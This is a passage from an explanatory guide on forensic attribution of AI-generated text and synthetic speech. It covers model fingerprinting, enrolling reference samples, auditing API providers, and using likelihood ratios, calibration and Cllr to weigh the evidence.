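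LLMmap also has trouble with derived models. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), it ranked the true parent first for only 5 of 22 derived models, and in the top three for 11. AdaptPrint identified the parent in 8 of 12 trials, but the trials covered only two lightly fine-tuned versions of one Llama model.

### When the true source is not on the list

A closed-set classifier divides its confidence among the listed models, and the shares always add up to 100%. With ten models, a common formula is

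share of model i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s₁₀))

where sᵢ is a score for how well the text fits model i. Suppose the list contains models A to J, but an eleventh model, K, wrote the questioned text. The text looks a little like C's writing, so C scores 4 and the other nine score 0. C's share is 54.6 / (54.6 + 9), or 86%.

A text that C did write might score 9 for C and 5 for each of the others. C's share would again be 86%, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. The share means that C fits better than the other nine models, but C may still fit poorly. In the earlier example, C's share would have been about 2% if the list had included K and K had scored 8. Sun and colleagues' classifier made this kind of mistake when it assigned most of Grok's replies to ChatGPT.

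One remedy is to answer "unknown" whenever the best score is low. With a cutoff of 6, the classifier would reject K's text and accept C's. But an unlisted, fine-tuned version of C might score 8 and pass as C, while a heavily edited text by C might score 5 and count as unknown. Another remedy is to train the classifier on an extra class of "other" models, but the examples for that class can come only from models that already exist.

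Image classifiers have the same weakness. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes a classifier trained on images from 17 generators and tested on images from ten others, with five random splits. The cutoff accepted 95% of images from the listed generators. As a group, fine-tuned versions of listed models were the hardest to reject, but the classifier also confidently assigned images from DALL·E 3 and Grok-2 to generators on its list.

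Improving a classifier's accuracy on listed models can make it more likely to mistake an unlisted model for a listed one. In *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (2026), storing a larger number of typical examples for each speech generator helped tell the listed generators apart, but also made an unlisted generator's output more likely to resemble a stored example.

AdaptPrint uses a different rule, accepting its best match only if it scores clearly higher than the second best. When Li and colleagues required a larger lead, the method rejected more unlisted models but also more correct matches. The rule is especially likely to reject correct matches when the list includes two closely related models, because the second-best match will then be close behind.

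### Live models and finished texts

LLMmap, AdaptPrint and the integer-sequence method are active methods, in which the examiner questions a live model and can choose questions that expose differences between models. A passive method has to work with a text that already exists. The blog post attacking the matplotlib programmer contains no list of 294 numbers, so the accuracy of the integer-sequence method is not evidence of how well anyone could attribute the post. Questioning the agent would identify only its current model, which may not be the one that wrote the post, because its operator had switched between several.

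Passive classifiers can work well when the list is short and the kind of text is familiar. Mikros cites a classifier for computer code that distinguished closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with over 97% accuracy. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) is a harder test, with book-length texts, some by models missing from the training data. It lets methods decline to name a source when their confidence is low, and counts this as a success if the model is unlisted and as a missed attribution if it is listed.

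Part of AdaptPrint might be adaptable to finished texts. Its continuation step needs nothing from the service beyond the answers already given, and with three answers this step alone identified the right model 66.2% of the time. An investigator could similarly give candidate models the first half of a questioned post and compare their continuations with the second half. But Li and colleagues knew the questions behind their texts and had designed those questions to produce stable answers, whereas the prompt behind a harmful post is usually unknown.

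## Comparing an output with enrolled reference samples

A bank that recognizes its customers by voice can add a new customer without rebuilding its software. To enroll, the customer speaks a few sentences, and the software stores measurements of them. On later calls, the software compares the caller's voice with those measurements, a step called speaker verification. An examiner can treat an AI model the same way, by enrolling samples of its output and then testing whether a questioned output came from it. Unlike a closed-set classifier, this procedure does not require the tool's developer to have known about the model in advance.

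### The procedure, step by step

Negroni, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Source Verification for Speech Deepfakes*, adapted speaker verification to synthetic speech. They start with a recording already known to be synthetic and ask whether a particular speech generator produced it. The method has five steps:

1. Train a neural network to tell many known generators apart. Negroni and colleagues used 41 generators and four-second clips.
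2. Discard the network's last layer, which names a generator, and keep the layer before it. For any clip, that layer outputs a list of numbers, an embedding, which summarizes the features that help distinguish generators.
3. Enroll the suspected generator by running five of its recordings through the network and storing the five embeddings.
4. Run the questioned recording through the same network, measure how similar its embedding is to each stored one, and keep the highest of the five scores.
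5. Accept the claim if that score exceeds a threshold.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when both embeddings point in the same direction. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the questioned recording's embedding was (3, 4). A reference at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and a reference at (5, 0) would score 15/25, or 0.60. The examiner would keep the higher score, 0.96. Using the highest score suits a generator with several voices, because the questioned recording then has to resemble only one of the references.

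A new generator requires no retraining because only the discarded layer depended on the list of generators. That layer has one output for each generator in the training data, so a closed-set classifier, which keeps the layer, needs a new output and more training for each generator added. The layer before it produces an embedding for any recording, including one from a generator released after training. These embeddings can distinguish a new generator only if the features that separate the training generators also separate new ones, which the examiner has to test.

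### Results on unfamiliar generators

None of the generators in Negroni and colleagues' main tests had appeared in the training data. The best of their four networks had an equal error rate (EER) of 4.8% on MLAAD, the multilingual collection of synthetic speech that also supplied the training clips. On two other collections, TIMIT-TTS and ASVspoof 2019, its EER was 8.7% and 25.5%. The other three networks had EERs of 8.3% to 15.0% on MLAAD and 27.0% to 34.6% on ASVspoof.

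Negroni and colleagues suspect that the low error rate on MLAAD is partly due to similar processing of the training and test clips, even though different generators produced them. ASVspoof also contains voice conversion systems, which alter a recording of a real speaker, but the network had trained only on speech from systems that read text aloud. An examiner with a real-world recording cannot know which of these error rates applies without testing the method on similar material.

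The generator's traces are faint, and ordinary processing can weaken them. The best network had these EERs after various alterations:

| Alteration | MLAAD | TIMIT-TTS | ASVspoof 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 8.7% | 25.5% |
| Added noise | 19.0% | 19.8% | 36.7% |
| MP3 compression | 15.0% | 15.4% | 39.7% |
| Simulated phone microphone | 19.2% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Speech enhancement | 37.6% | 52.4% | 31.8% |

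Speech enhancement, which makes a noisy recording easier to understand, reduced the method's performance the most on average. On TIMIT-TTS, the method did no better than guessing after enhancement. Negroni and colleagues think enhancement removes the generator's artifacts along with the noise. An investigator who cleans up a recording to transcribe it should therefore keep the original for the comparison.

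### Mistaking the voice for the generator

Generators differ in the voices they produce, so a network trained to recognize generators may learn to recognize voices instead. Negroni and colleagues trained one network on ten generators that all used the same voice and another on ten generators with many voices. The second network had lower equal error rates on the three test sets with many voices (12.7% to 28.1%, against 22.4% to 37.2% for the first). But it did worse on a test set where every generator used the same voice (31.6% against 28.0%), apparently because it relied on differences between voices.

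Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Speaker Traits for Deepfake Source Verification*, measured this overlap directly by using embeddings meant to identify the generator to decide whether two clips had the same speaker. The EER was 15.3%, so the embeddings contained a good deal of information about the voice. They then trained a network with a penalty for embeddings that resembled those of a speaker-recognition system. On unfamiliar generators, the EER fell from 7.2% to 4.1% for pairs of clips with similar voices and from 9.8% to 7.1% for pairs with different voices. However, most of the improvement came from a different way of measuring distance between embeddings, introduced at the same time, which alone lowered the EERs to 4.5% and 7.5%.

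Two generators with the same design and training data may be impossible to tell apart. In *The Hidden Cost of Pairwise Verification in Synthetic Speech Source Tracing*, Firc, Lička and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers that each had only to distinguish one generator from another. The equal error rate (EER) was 49% for the large and mini versions of the Parler generator, and 50%, which is chance, for two versions of VITS trained on the same voice. For Bark and Bark-Small, which share training data, the EER was 39%, but it was only 2% for Bark-Small and a version of Bark trained on other data. A match may therefore indicate that two recordings come from systems with the same training data, without showing which system produced them.

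The language of the training data made less difference. A network that Negroni and colleagues trained on English generators had an EER of 18.2% on English test clips, compared with 21.0% for a network trained on other languages. On Chinese clips, the English-trained network did worse, with an EER of 19.7% compared with 13.4%. These experiments varied the training language, so they do not show what happens when the reference sample and the questioned recording are in different languages.

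### Better comparisons and more samples

*Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes*, a follow-up by Negroni, Salvi and colleagues (2025), replaced the cosine with a second small network trained on pairs of clips to judge whether they share a source. With a single reference clip, this reduced the EER on unfamiliar MLAAD generators from 18.6% to 10.5%, but the gains were small on TIMIT-TTS (33.0% to 31.1%) and ASVspoof (28.6% to 25.6%). Firc and colleagues, however, built several pair-trained systems on a different speech network, and all of them had higher error rates on MLAAD than a classifier's embeddings compared with a plain cosine.

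Training on more generators seems to help more consistently. In *VeriSpoof*, Xiao and Dang (2026) adapted an audio language model, which takes recordings as well as text, to answer questions such as whether two clips come from the same generator. They trained the larger version on 211 balanced sources of synthetic speech. On pairs of single clips, its EER was 6.2% for new models with a familiar architecture and 15.0% for new architectures. A version trained on far less data had EERs of 13.8% and 20.3% on the same pairs. Added noise, echo and compression still raised the larger version's EER to between 23% and 30%. Because the model compares two clips directly, it can also be useful when neither has a known source. An examiner can compare two conversations in a similar way.

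Adding reference samples is the easiest improvement for an examiner to make. Firc and colleagues rebuilt Negroni's original method and obtained an EER of 8.0% with one reference recording and 5.5% with five. Wang, Ao and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Deepfake Verification*, averaged the embeddings of several clips instead of using the highest score:

| Reference clips | Questioned clips | EER, ADD 2023 | EER, recent generators |
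|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 14.8% | 30.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.2% | 17.0% |

The first collection, ADD 2023, appears to have also supplied some of the training data. The second contains demonstration clips from eight recent generators and is probably closer to what an investigator would face. The bottom row also requires five questioned clips known to share a source, so the middle row applies to a single threatening voice message.

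An equal error rate (EER) is measured at a threshold chosen after seeing the test scores, but an examiner has to set the threshold beforehand. Wang and colleagues set theirs on separate validation data and kept it unchanged as they added clips. With five clips on each side, they wrongly accepted 84.1% of the different-source pairs from the recent generators as same-source, although the EER for the same comparison was 17.0%. Averaging had probably raised all the scores, including those of different-source pairs. An examiner who changes the number of reference samples therefore has to set the threshold again.

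A forensic threshold would usually be much stricter than the one that gives the EER, because a false match could implicate the wrong party. When Firc and colleagues allowed only one false match per thousand different-source pairs, their version of Negroni's method, with one reference clip, recognized 21.8% of the true matches on MLAAD. It recognized only 1.25% on STOPA, a collection absent from its training data. Even a score above a strict threshold must be converted to a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly the evidence supports a match.

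### Enrolling a language model by its one-word answers

Bruckner's method for language models follows the same plan but skips the first step. It needs no trained network because it only counts how often a model gives each answer.

The ten tasks are to pick a random number from 1 to 100, a random number from 1 to 10, a favorite number, a random letter, word, color, animal and city, and a favorite color, and to flip a coin. Each task is written in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes forty prompts. Bruckner sent each prompt 30 times, or 15 times for expensive models, at a temperature of 1 and with a system prompt requiring a one-word answer. He turned off reasoning and excluded models that cannot answer without it, so many recent models are missing from the results.

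To enroll a model, the examiner stores its forty sets of answer frequencies. The examiner then collects answers from the service in question and compares the frequencies prompt by prompt. The 0-to-1 distance that Bruckner reports is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ H(P) − ½ H(Q)

P and Q are the two sets of frequencies, and M is their average. H is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is 0 if every answer is the same and grows as the answers spread out.

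Suppose one model answers "heads" 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, for an average of 70%. The entropies are 0.469 for the first model, 1 for the second and 0.881 for the average. The divergence is the entropy of the average minus the mean of the two models' entropies, which is 0.881 − 0.735, or about 0.15. The method averages the divergences over all the prompts and accepts the claimed identity if the result is low enough.

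Two samples from the same source diverge somewhat by chance. A model that flips a fair coin might answer "heads" 9 times out of 15 in one batch and 6 times in the next, which gives a divergence of 0.03. With a hundred possible answers and only 15 repetitions, chance differences are usually larger. This is one reason two halves of the answers from a single deployment typically diverged by 0.140.

The EER of 7.3% applies to the full set of forty prompts. Bruckner also picked random subsets of the prompts to see how much an auditor could save:

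| Prompts used | EER |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 7.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the first eight prompts. An audit with 16 prompts, each run 15 times, takes 240 queries and costs a few cents at most. The error rates are uncertain because there were only 165 same-model trials, so an equal error rate of 7.3% corresponds to about 12 wrongly rejected models.

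### Looking for relatives among the enrolled models

The same distances can suggest which family a model belongs to. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbor and was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. All the models assigned to the GLM family belonged there, but half of those assigned to Qwen belonged to other families.

Bruckner measured a distance of 0.141 between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and an openly released Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. That is almost exactly the typical distance between two halves of one deployment's answers. Bruckner compared about 13,500 pairs of models, and in a search that large some unrelated models will look alike. But 0.141 is far below the usual range for different models, so the finding justifies asking Writer how it built Palmyra X5. It does not show whether Palmyra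 is a copy, a licensed version or a further-trained descendant.

By contrast, the Nemotron model mentioned earlier descends from Llama but more closely resembles Qwen. Bruckner concludes that heavy post-training can overwrite the signs of a model's ancestry. Cogito v2.1 kept those signs. Its developer trained it from a DeepSeek base model, and its three nearest neighbors were all DeepSeek models. A close match is therefore a reason to investigate whether two models are related, but the lack of a close match is weak evidence that they are not.

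### Two halves of one session

Bruckner's same-model trials resemble cutting one recording of a speaker in half and comparing the halves. Both halves share the microphone, the room and the speaker's mood, so they are more alike than recordings made a month apart. Bruckner split each model's outputs by alternating repetitions, so an update or provider fault during collection would have affected both halves about equally.

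A real audit compares an endpoint with a reference that someone collected elsewhere or earlier. The comparison across providers came closest to testing this. It covered 34 pairs of deployments that supposedly ran the same model. In ten of them, the two deployments were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. The largest distance was 0.716, between Llama 3.2 3B on Cloudflare and on Parasail, which is well above the typical distance between different models. The distance between GPT-4 served by OpenAI and by Microsoft's Azure was 0.392.

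Some of these providers may have altered the model or served another one, in which case the method was right to flag them. Others may have produced different outputs for legitimate reasons, such as different software. Bruckner cannot tell which, because no one outside the providers knows what they were running. The AUC of 0.880 across providers may therefore understate the method's performance, while the 0.971 from split halves overstates how well it would perform in most real audits. Bruckner did not measure drift over several months, so neither figure accounts for it.

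### Collecting a reference sample

The most important rule these results suggest is to produce the reference sample under the same conditions as the questioned output, including the prompt, system prompt, temperature, language and length. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran several auditing methods on honest services under six combinations of role instructions, temperature and supplied documents. A method that compares the distributions of two services' completions raised false alarms in 29 of 30 trials, LLMmap, the eight-query tool, in 19, and a method that uses random choices, as Bruckner's does, in six. In tests of 16 models without these variations, the first two methods had raised one and five false alarms, respectively.

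Fang and colleagues' own method raised none. They use obscure factual questions with numerical answers. They rephrase each question and change the settings, and keep only the questions that the reference model answers the same way every time, whether right or wrong. An auditor can therefore compare a service with the reference without knowing exactly how the service is set up.

An examiner cannot choose what a harmful post contains. If its prompt is unknown, the examiner can collect reference samples under several plausible prompts and check whether the conclusion depends on which prompt is used. For speech, the references should also match the questioned clip in voice and duration where possible. In the follow-up by Negroni and colleagues, shortening the clips from four seconds to half a second raised the equal error rate from 14.5% to 24.9%.

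The reference also has to come from a trusted source. If an auditor enrolls "GPT-5.4" through a reseller that secretly serves a cheaper model, the comparison will fail an honest service and may pass a dishonest one. The safest sources are usually the developer's own service and openly released weights that the examiner runs. Fang and colleagues bought access through an aggregator, a company that passes requests on to many providers. They specified the provider for each model and turned off the feature that switches to another provider when the first is busy. Without such precautions, one reference sample can contain output from several deployments. An examiner should also consider whether someone might have planted false samples under the model's name.

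Reference samples should include enough repetitions to show how much the source varies. Fang and colleagues put their questions to each reference model again and counted how often the new answers contradicted the earlier ones. GPT-5.4's did so on 1.6% of the questions and GLM-4.7-Flash's on 16.2%. A 10% mismatch would be suspicious in a service that claims to run GPT-5.4 but unremarkable in one that claims to run GLM-4.7-Flash. Fang and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each model from its own rate of disagreement. Spreading the repetitions over several days would also capture variation that a single session misses.

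The examiner should record the date, provider, exact model name, prompts and settings so that others can check the comparison later. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) describes a procedure in which the examiner fixes the reference data and the threshold before testing, and saves each raw response before any software cleans it up. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents the examiner from adjusting it, perhaps unconsciously, to get the expected result.

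### Renewing the sample

A reference sample can go out of date without any visible sign. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change that can happen under the same model name. In "version drift", the provider keeps the model but delivers it differently. In "product drift", the provider replaces or removes the model, so an earlier audit result no longer describes the model in use, but you can't tell this from the result.

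How often to renew the reference sample depends on the method. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that some fingerprinting methods are designed to ignore small changes in a model, while change detectors are designed to detect them. A reference sample for such a fingerprinting method may remain valid after a minor update. To decide when to renew it, an auditor can use a change detector, or repeat a few of the original prompts before each audit and check that the new answers still agree with the earlier ones.

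Old reference samples should be kept when new ones are collected. An auditor of a live service needs the newest samples, but an investigator examining a post from February needs samples from the model as it was in February. A sample collected in June could differ from the post because of an update in April, even if the model's name never changed.

### When the suspected model is gone

Developers regularly withdraw models, sometimes before an investigation has begun. The best precaution is to collect samples from all the plausible models as soon as an incident comes to light, before anyone has decided which one to suspect. If a model has already been withdrawn and no samples were collected, the examiner has a few weaker options.

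The same checkpoint may still be available after its developer stops serving it. If the developer released the weights, the examiner can run them. Another provider may also still serve the model, but the examiner would then need to allow for differences between the two providers, perhaps by measuring them on a related model that both still offer.

The next possibility is archived output, since customers may have saved conversations and researchers often publish the responses they collected. Bruckner, for example, released all the raw answers from the 165 models with their dates and providers. An archive is useful only if it contains the right kind of material. One-word answers, for instance, don't help attribute a blog post. The examiner also has to rely on the archive's labels, since nobody can query the model again to check them.

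A successor is a poor substitute for a withdrawn model, given how much accuracy Ko and colleagues' classifier lost on newer versions of the models it was trained on. If a questioned text resembles the successor's writing, that supports at most an attribution to the model family. If it doesn't, the withdrawn model may still have written it. The examiner can get some idea of how much the two models are likely to differ by comparing other pairs of successive models from the same developer.

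For synthetic speech, a written description can partly replace reference recordings. Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Audio-Text Contrastive Retrieval*, trained a system to match recordings with technical descriptions of the generators that made them. They tested it on generators it had not been trained on, using 298 descriptions, one for each combination of generator and language. It ranked the correct description first for 34.7% of the clips and identified the correct generator, regardless of language, for 44.3%. When it chose the wrong description, it still identified the vocoder, the component that produces the final sound wave, 52.2% of the time. This method could help narrow an investigation, but it is much weaker than comparison with reference recordings.

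Sometimes none of these options yields a usable reference, so the claim about the withdrawn model remains untested. If an examiner then compares the questioned output with samples from every available model and finds no match, that is weak evidence that the withdrawn model produced it, because other withdrawn or unreleased models would explain the result equally well.

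## From a similarity score to the strength of evidence

In the test by Schaeffer and colleagues, about 80% of the models' replies compared time to a river. Suppose a questioned text makes this comparison, and the suspected model makes it 90% of the time. The match is almost no evidence that the suspected model wrote the text, because other models make the comparison nearly as often. Now suppose the text also contains an odd phrase that appears in 9% of the suspected model's replies and 0.1% of other models' replies. Although the suspected model rarely uses the phrase, it is strong evidence because the other models use it only one-ninetieth as often.

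A similarity score measures only how closely two outputs agree. The examiner also has to find out how typical the shared features are, meaning how common they are among the other sources that could have produced the questioned output.

### The likelihood ratio

Forensic statisticians combine similarity and typicality in one number. The examiner begins by stating two propositions that cannot both be true, such as:

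- The suspected model produced the questioned output.
- Another model from the relevant population produced it.

The likelihood ratio (LR) compares the probability of the evidence under the two propositions:

LR = P(evidence | suspected model) / P(evidence | another model)

*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) explains that the numerator measures similarity and the denominator measures typicality. The ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, for the river comparison and 0.09/0.001, or 90, for the odd phrase. A ratio of 1 favors neither proposition, and a ratio below 1 favors another model.

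Bayes' theorem shows how much the evidence should change someone's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR

The odds are the probability of one proposition divided by the probability of the other. If an investigator initially thinks there is a 10% probability that the suspected model is the source, the prior odds are 1 to 9. A ratio of 90 raises these to 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. If the initial probability were only 0.1%, the same ratio would raise it to about 8%.

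The examiner reports the ratio and leaves the prior odds to the judge, jury or investigator, who knows the rest of the evidence. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues, 2026) says that an expert who tells a court outright who wrote a disputed text oversteps this role.

### Choosing the alternative

The denominator depends on which other sources the examiner considers. Morrison and colleagues note that the relevant population can be a large group of speakers, a small group or even one other person. For AI models, the choice matters most when the suspected model has close relatives. Suppose the features of a questioned post have a probability of 0.30 if the suspected model wrote it:

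| Alternative source | Probability of the features | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated model | 0.003 | 100 |
| A sibling from the same family | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| One of ten equally likely models, including one sibling | 0.023 | 13 |

All three ratios are correct, but each applies to a different question. The post is strong evidence against an unrelated model but almost no evidence about which sibling wrote it. In the bottom row, the sibling is one of ten alternatives, but it contributes 88% of the denominator. An examiner who left it out would report a ratio of 100 instead of 13.

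The facts of the case should determine the population. If an agent's records show that it could call only three models, the other two are the alternatives. A model released after the post appeared cannot have written it. If a person might have written the post, human writers belong in the population too.

The comparison texts also have to be the same kind of writing as the questioned text. *Grammar as a behavioral biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests of a method that checks whether a questioned text is closer to the suspected author's writing than to texts by other people. When the questioned texts were chat logs, the method was right 92% of the time with chat logs as the comparison texts. With business emails or academic articles, it was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A similar mismatch could mislead an examiner who compares a questioned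 blog post with other models' answers to factual questions.

### What a "match" is worth

Most studies of model attribution report error rates, but a reader can derive a likelihood ratio from them. For a "match", the ratio is the share of same-source pairs that the method accepts, divided by the share of different-source pairs that it accepts. At the equal error rate of 7.3% that Bruckner measured with one-word answers, these shares are 92.7% and 7.3%:

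LR of a match = 0.927 / 0.073 ≈ 12.7

Suppose an unidentified service is equally likely to be running any of the 165 models in that study, and its answers match model A. The prior odds for A are 1 to 164. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 12.7 gives posterior odds of 0.077, or a probability of about 7%. If the examiner compared the service with all 165 models, the true model would probably match, but so would about 12 of the other 164. Any one match would then have about a one in 13 chance of being the right one.

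The false-match rate of 7.3% is the probability of a match if another model is the source. Concluding from this rate that A is 92.7% likely to be the source is called the prosecutor's fallacy. It means mistaking the false-match rate for the probability that another model is the source, given a match.

A customer who already trusts a provider would draw a different conclusion from the same match. If the customer thinks there is a 90% chance that the provider runs the advertised model, the prior odds are 9 to 1. The match raises them to 114 to 1, or a probability of about 99%.

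However, this calculation assumes that a dishonest provider would pick its substitute at random. Bruckner's different-model trials compared each model with all 164 others, most of them unrelated. A provider trying to save money might well choose a smaller model from the same family. If that model passed the test half the time, the ratio would be 0.927/0.5, or about 1.9, and a match would raise the customer's confidence only from 90% to 94%.

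Reducing a score to "match" or "no match" also discards information. Every match gets a ratio of 12.7 and every non-match gets 0.073/0.927, or about 0.08, no matter how far the score was from the threshold. Two services with almost identical scores could fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so that one result favors the advertised model by 12.7 to 1 and the other counts against it by the same factor. Near the threshold, the evidence may be too weak to favor either conclusion.

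### Calibration

An examiner can avoid this loss by converting each score to its own likelihood ratio. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) compares this step to correcting weather forecasts. If it rains on only 60% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, the forecasts are too confident, and anyone with a record of past forecasts and weather can correct them. Calibration corrects similarity scores in the same way, using pairs of texts whose sources are known.

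The most common method is logistic regression:

1. The examiner collects pairs of outputs that resemble the two sides of the case. In some pairs both outputs come from the same model, and in the others they come from different models.
2. The examiner computes the similarity score for each pair.
3. A computer finds the values of a and b that best predict which pairs share a source, using the formula ln LR = a + b × score.
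4. The examiner puts the score from the case into the formula.

Suppose the scores run from 0 to 100 and the best values are a = −6 and b = 0.1. A score of 60 then gives a ratio of 1, so it favors neither side. A score of 83 gives about 10, and a score of 37 gives about 0.1.

In the third step, the same-source and different-source groups must have equal total weight. Logistic regression estimates posterior odds, which equal the likelihood ratio only when the prior odds are 1. Bruckner's study had 165 same-model trials and 27,060 different-model trials. Without reweighting, a formula fitted to these trials would include prior odds of 1 to 164, making every likelihood ratio 164 times too small.

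Calibration does not change which pairs score highest, so it cannot fix a method that fails to separate same-source from different-source pairs. It can also mislead if the calibration pairs differ from the case. For example, a formula fitted to unrelated models would overstate the evidence when the real alternative is a sibling model. How the examiner forms the different-source pairs matters too. Barlow and colleagues point out that pairing other authors' writing with the questioned text can give systematically different ratios from pairing it with the suspected author's writing, and that there is little research on which is better.

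Forensic linguists often struggle to find suitable calibration texts. Genuine threats, for example, are rare and hard to obtain. An examiner of AI models can generate calibration texts, but matching them to the conditions of the case is hard when the prompt is unknown.

### Tippett plots and Cllr

To check a calibrated method, the examiner runs it on new pairs of known origin and examines the resulting ratios. A Tippett plot shows all of them, with the logarithm of the ratio on the horizontal axis. The same-source curve rises to the right and shows the share of same-source pairs with a ratio at or below each value. The different-source curve rises to the left and shows the share of different-source pairs with a ratio at or above each value.

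At a ratio of 1, the heights of the curves show how often the method favored the wrong proposition. Their far ends show how misleading its ratios could be. If both curves lie too far to the right, all the ratios are too high. The plot also shows the normal range of ratios. Morrison and colleagues would be suspicious of a ratio of 10,000 in a case if no test pair had produced one above 100.

The log-likelihood-ratio cost, Cllr, summarizes the same ratios in one number:

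Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source pairs]

A large ratio costs little for a same-source pair and a lot for a different-source pair. Suppose a test has three pairs of each kind:

| Pair | Likelihood ratio | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | 20 | 0.07 |
| Same source | 5 | 0.26 |
| Same source | 0.5 | 1.58 |
| Different source | 0.05 | 0.07 |
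| Different source | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| Different source | 2 | 1.58 |

The average penalty is 0.64 for each kind of pair, so Cllr is also about 0.64. A perfect method's Cllr would approach 0. A method that always gave a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, would have a Cllr of exactly 1.

Unlike an error rate, Cllr depends on how wrong each answer is. If the same-source ratio of 0.5 were 0.001 instead, the method would still favor the wrong side for one same-source pair in three. But the penalty for that pair would rise from 1.58 to about 10, and Cllr would rise to 2.0, which means that relying on the method would be worse than ignoring it.

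Cllr can be high because a method separates the pairs poorly or because its likelihood ratios are on the wrong scale. In an artificial example, Morrison and colleagues reduced Cllr from 1.068 to 0.698 by calibration alone. Another calibrated system, which separated the pairs better, had a Cllr of 0.307.

### Scores that leave out typicality

Calibration does not make up for a score that ignores typicality. The cosine between two embeddings and the distance between two sets of one-word answers both measure only how alike two samples are. Morrison (2015), in *Calculation of Forensic Likelihood Ratios*, used simulations to show why typicality matters.

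In the simulated population, the sources' averages varied around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and each source's measurements varied around its own average with a standard deviation of 1. If a suspect's average and the questioned measurement are both 0, the most common value, the true likelihood ratio is about 2.2. If both are 2, the ratio is about 3.3, and if both are 4, it is about 11, because other sources produce those values less often. A score based only on the difference between the suspect's average and the questioned measurement would lead to the same ratio in all three cases, because that difference is always zero.

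Morrison found that scores based only on similarity approximated the true ratios poorly. Scores that also took typicality into account approximated them reasonably well, provided they were converted to ratios with a suitable method.

Forensic scientists still disagree about whether to use similarity-only scores. In Ghatpande and colleagues' summary of the dispute, some critics reject the scores on theoretical grounds, defenders point to their practicality, and another researcher accepts them if they demonstrably do better than the prior odds alone. Ghatpande and colleagues used cosine similarity for some of their own comparisons because they had only two texts per author, and the alternative they considered needs several.

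A calibrated similarity score can be right on average but still tends to understate the evidence against an unusual model and overstate it against an ordinary one. The practical case for relying on similarity alone is also weaker for AI models than for speakers, since an examiner can usually collect many samples from each model. Comparing the questioned output with samples from the alternative models as well as the suspected one would show how typical the output's features are.

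### Combining several outputs

Investigators often have more than one output from the same source. If each of ten messages has a likelihood ratio of 2, multiplying the ratios gives 1,024. Morrison and colleagues warn that this product is accurate only if all the ratios concern the same two propositions and the pieces of evidence are statistically independent.

Messages from one AI agent may not be independent. Suppose its system prompt asks for short, blunt replies, and the suspected model usually writes that way without being asked. All ten messages would then resemble the suspected model for the same reason, and counting it ten times would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Multiplication would be justified if the examiner knew the prompts and settings under each proposition and each message came from a separate conversation, because the random draws behind the messages would then be independent.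 In most investigations, the examiner does not know the prompts and settings.

Several measurements of one text raise the same problem. Word choice and punctuation may both reflect an instruction to write informally. Ghatpande and colleagues handle this with fusion, which extends logistic regression to several scores:

ln LR = a + b₁ × score₁ + b₂ × score₂ + …

When two scores carry mostly the same information, the fitted weights reduce their combined effect. But the weights reflect only the dependence found in the calibration data, so if a case might involve texts written under shared instructions, the calibration data should include such texts.

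The opposite mistake is to dismiss a ratio because it is close to 1, which Morrison and colleagues call the defense attorney's fallacy. Five independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 3 each give a combined ratio of 243, because the ratios of independent evidence multiply.

### Calibrated ratios for human writers

Two studies from 2026 report calibrated results for human authorship. Ghatpande and colleagues tested pairs of Japanese blog posts, each about 1,000 characters long, by 2,287 authors. They compared five systems based on features such as two-character sequences and comma placement, and two based on embeddings from language models. Individually, the systems had Cllrs between 0.39 and 0.84. The best fusion combined five of the seven and had a Cllr of 0.325, of which only 0.033 came from poor calibration.

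Its most misleading ratios were about 65 to 1 in favor of the same author for two different authors, and about 250 to 1 against for two posts by the same author. The method also gave one correct pair a ratio of 10²⁸, which Ghatpande and colleagues call implausibly large, even by the standards of DNA evidence. So a low Cllr does not guarantee that every ratio is believable, especially at the extremes.

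Barlow and colleagues studied LambdaG, a method developed by Nini and colleagues. It builds a simple language model of the suspected author's grammar and similar models from other people's writing. For each word in the questioned text, it divides the word's probability under the author's model by its probability under each of the others, and it combines the logarithms of these ratios into a score. The score has the form of a log likelihood ratio and accounts for typicality, but before calibration it greatly exaggerates the strength of the evidence. On a scale where 4 means 10,000 to 1, many texts scored between 50 and 100, and the highest score was 3,322. The uncalibrated Cllr was above 1 on all 12 collections in the original tests.

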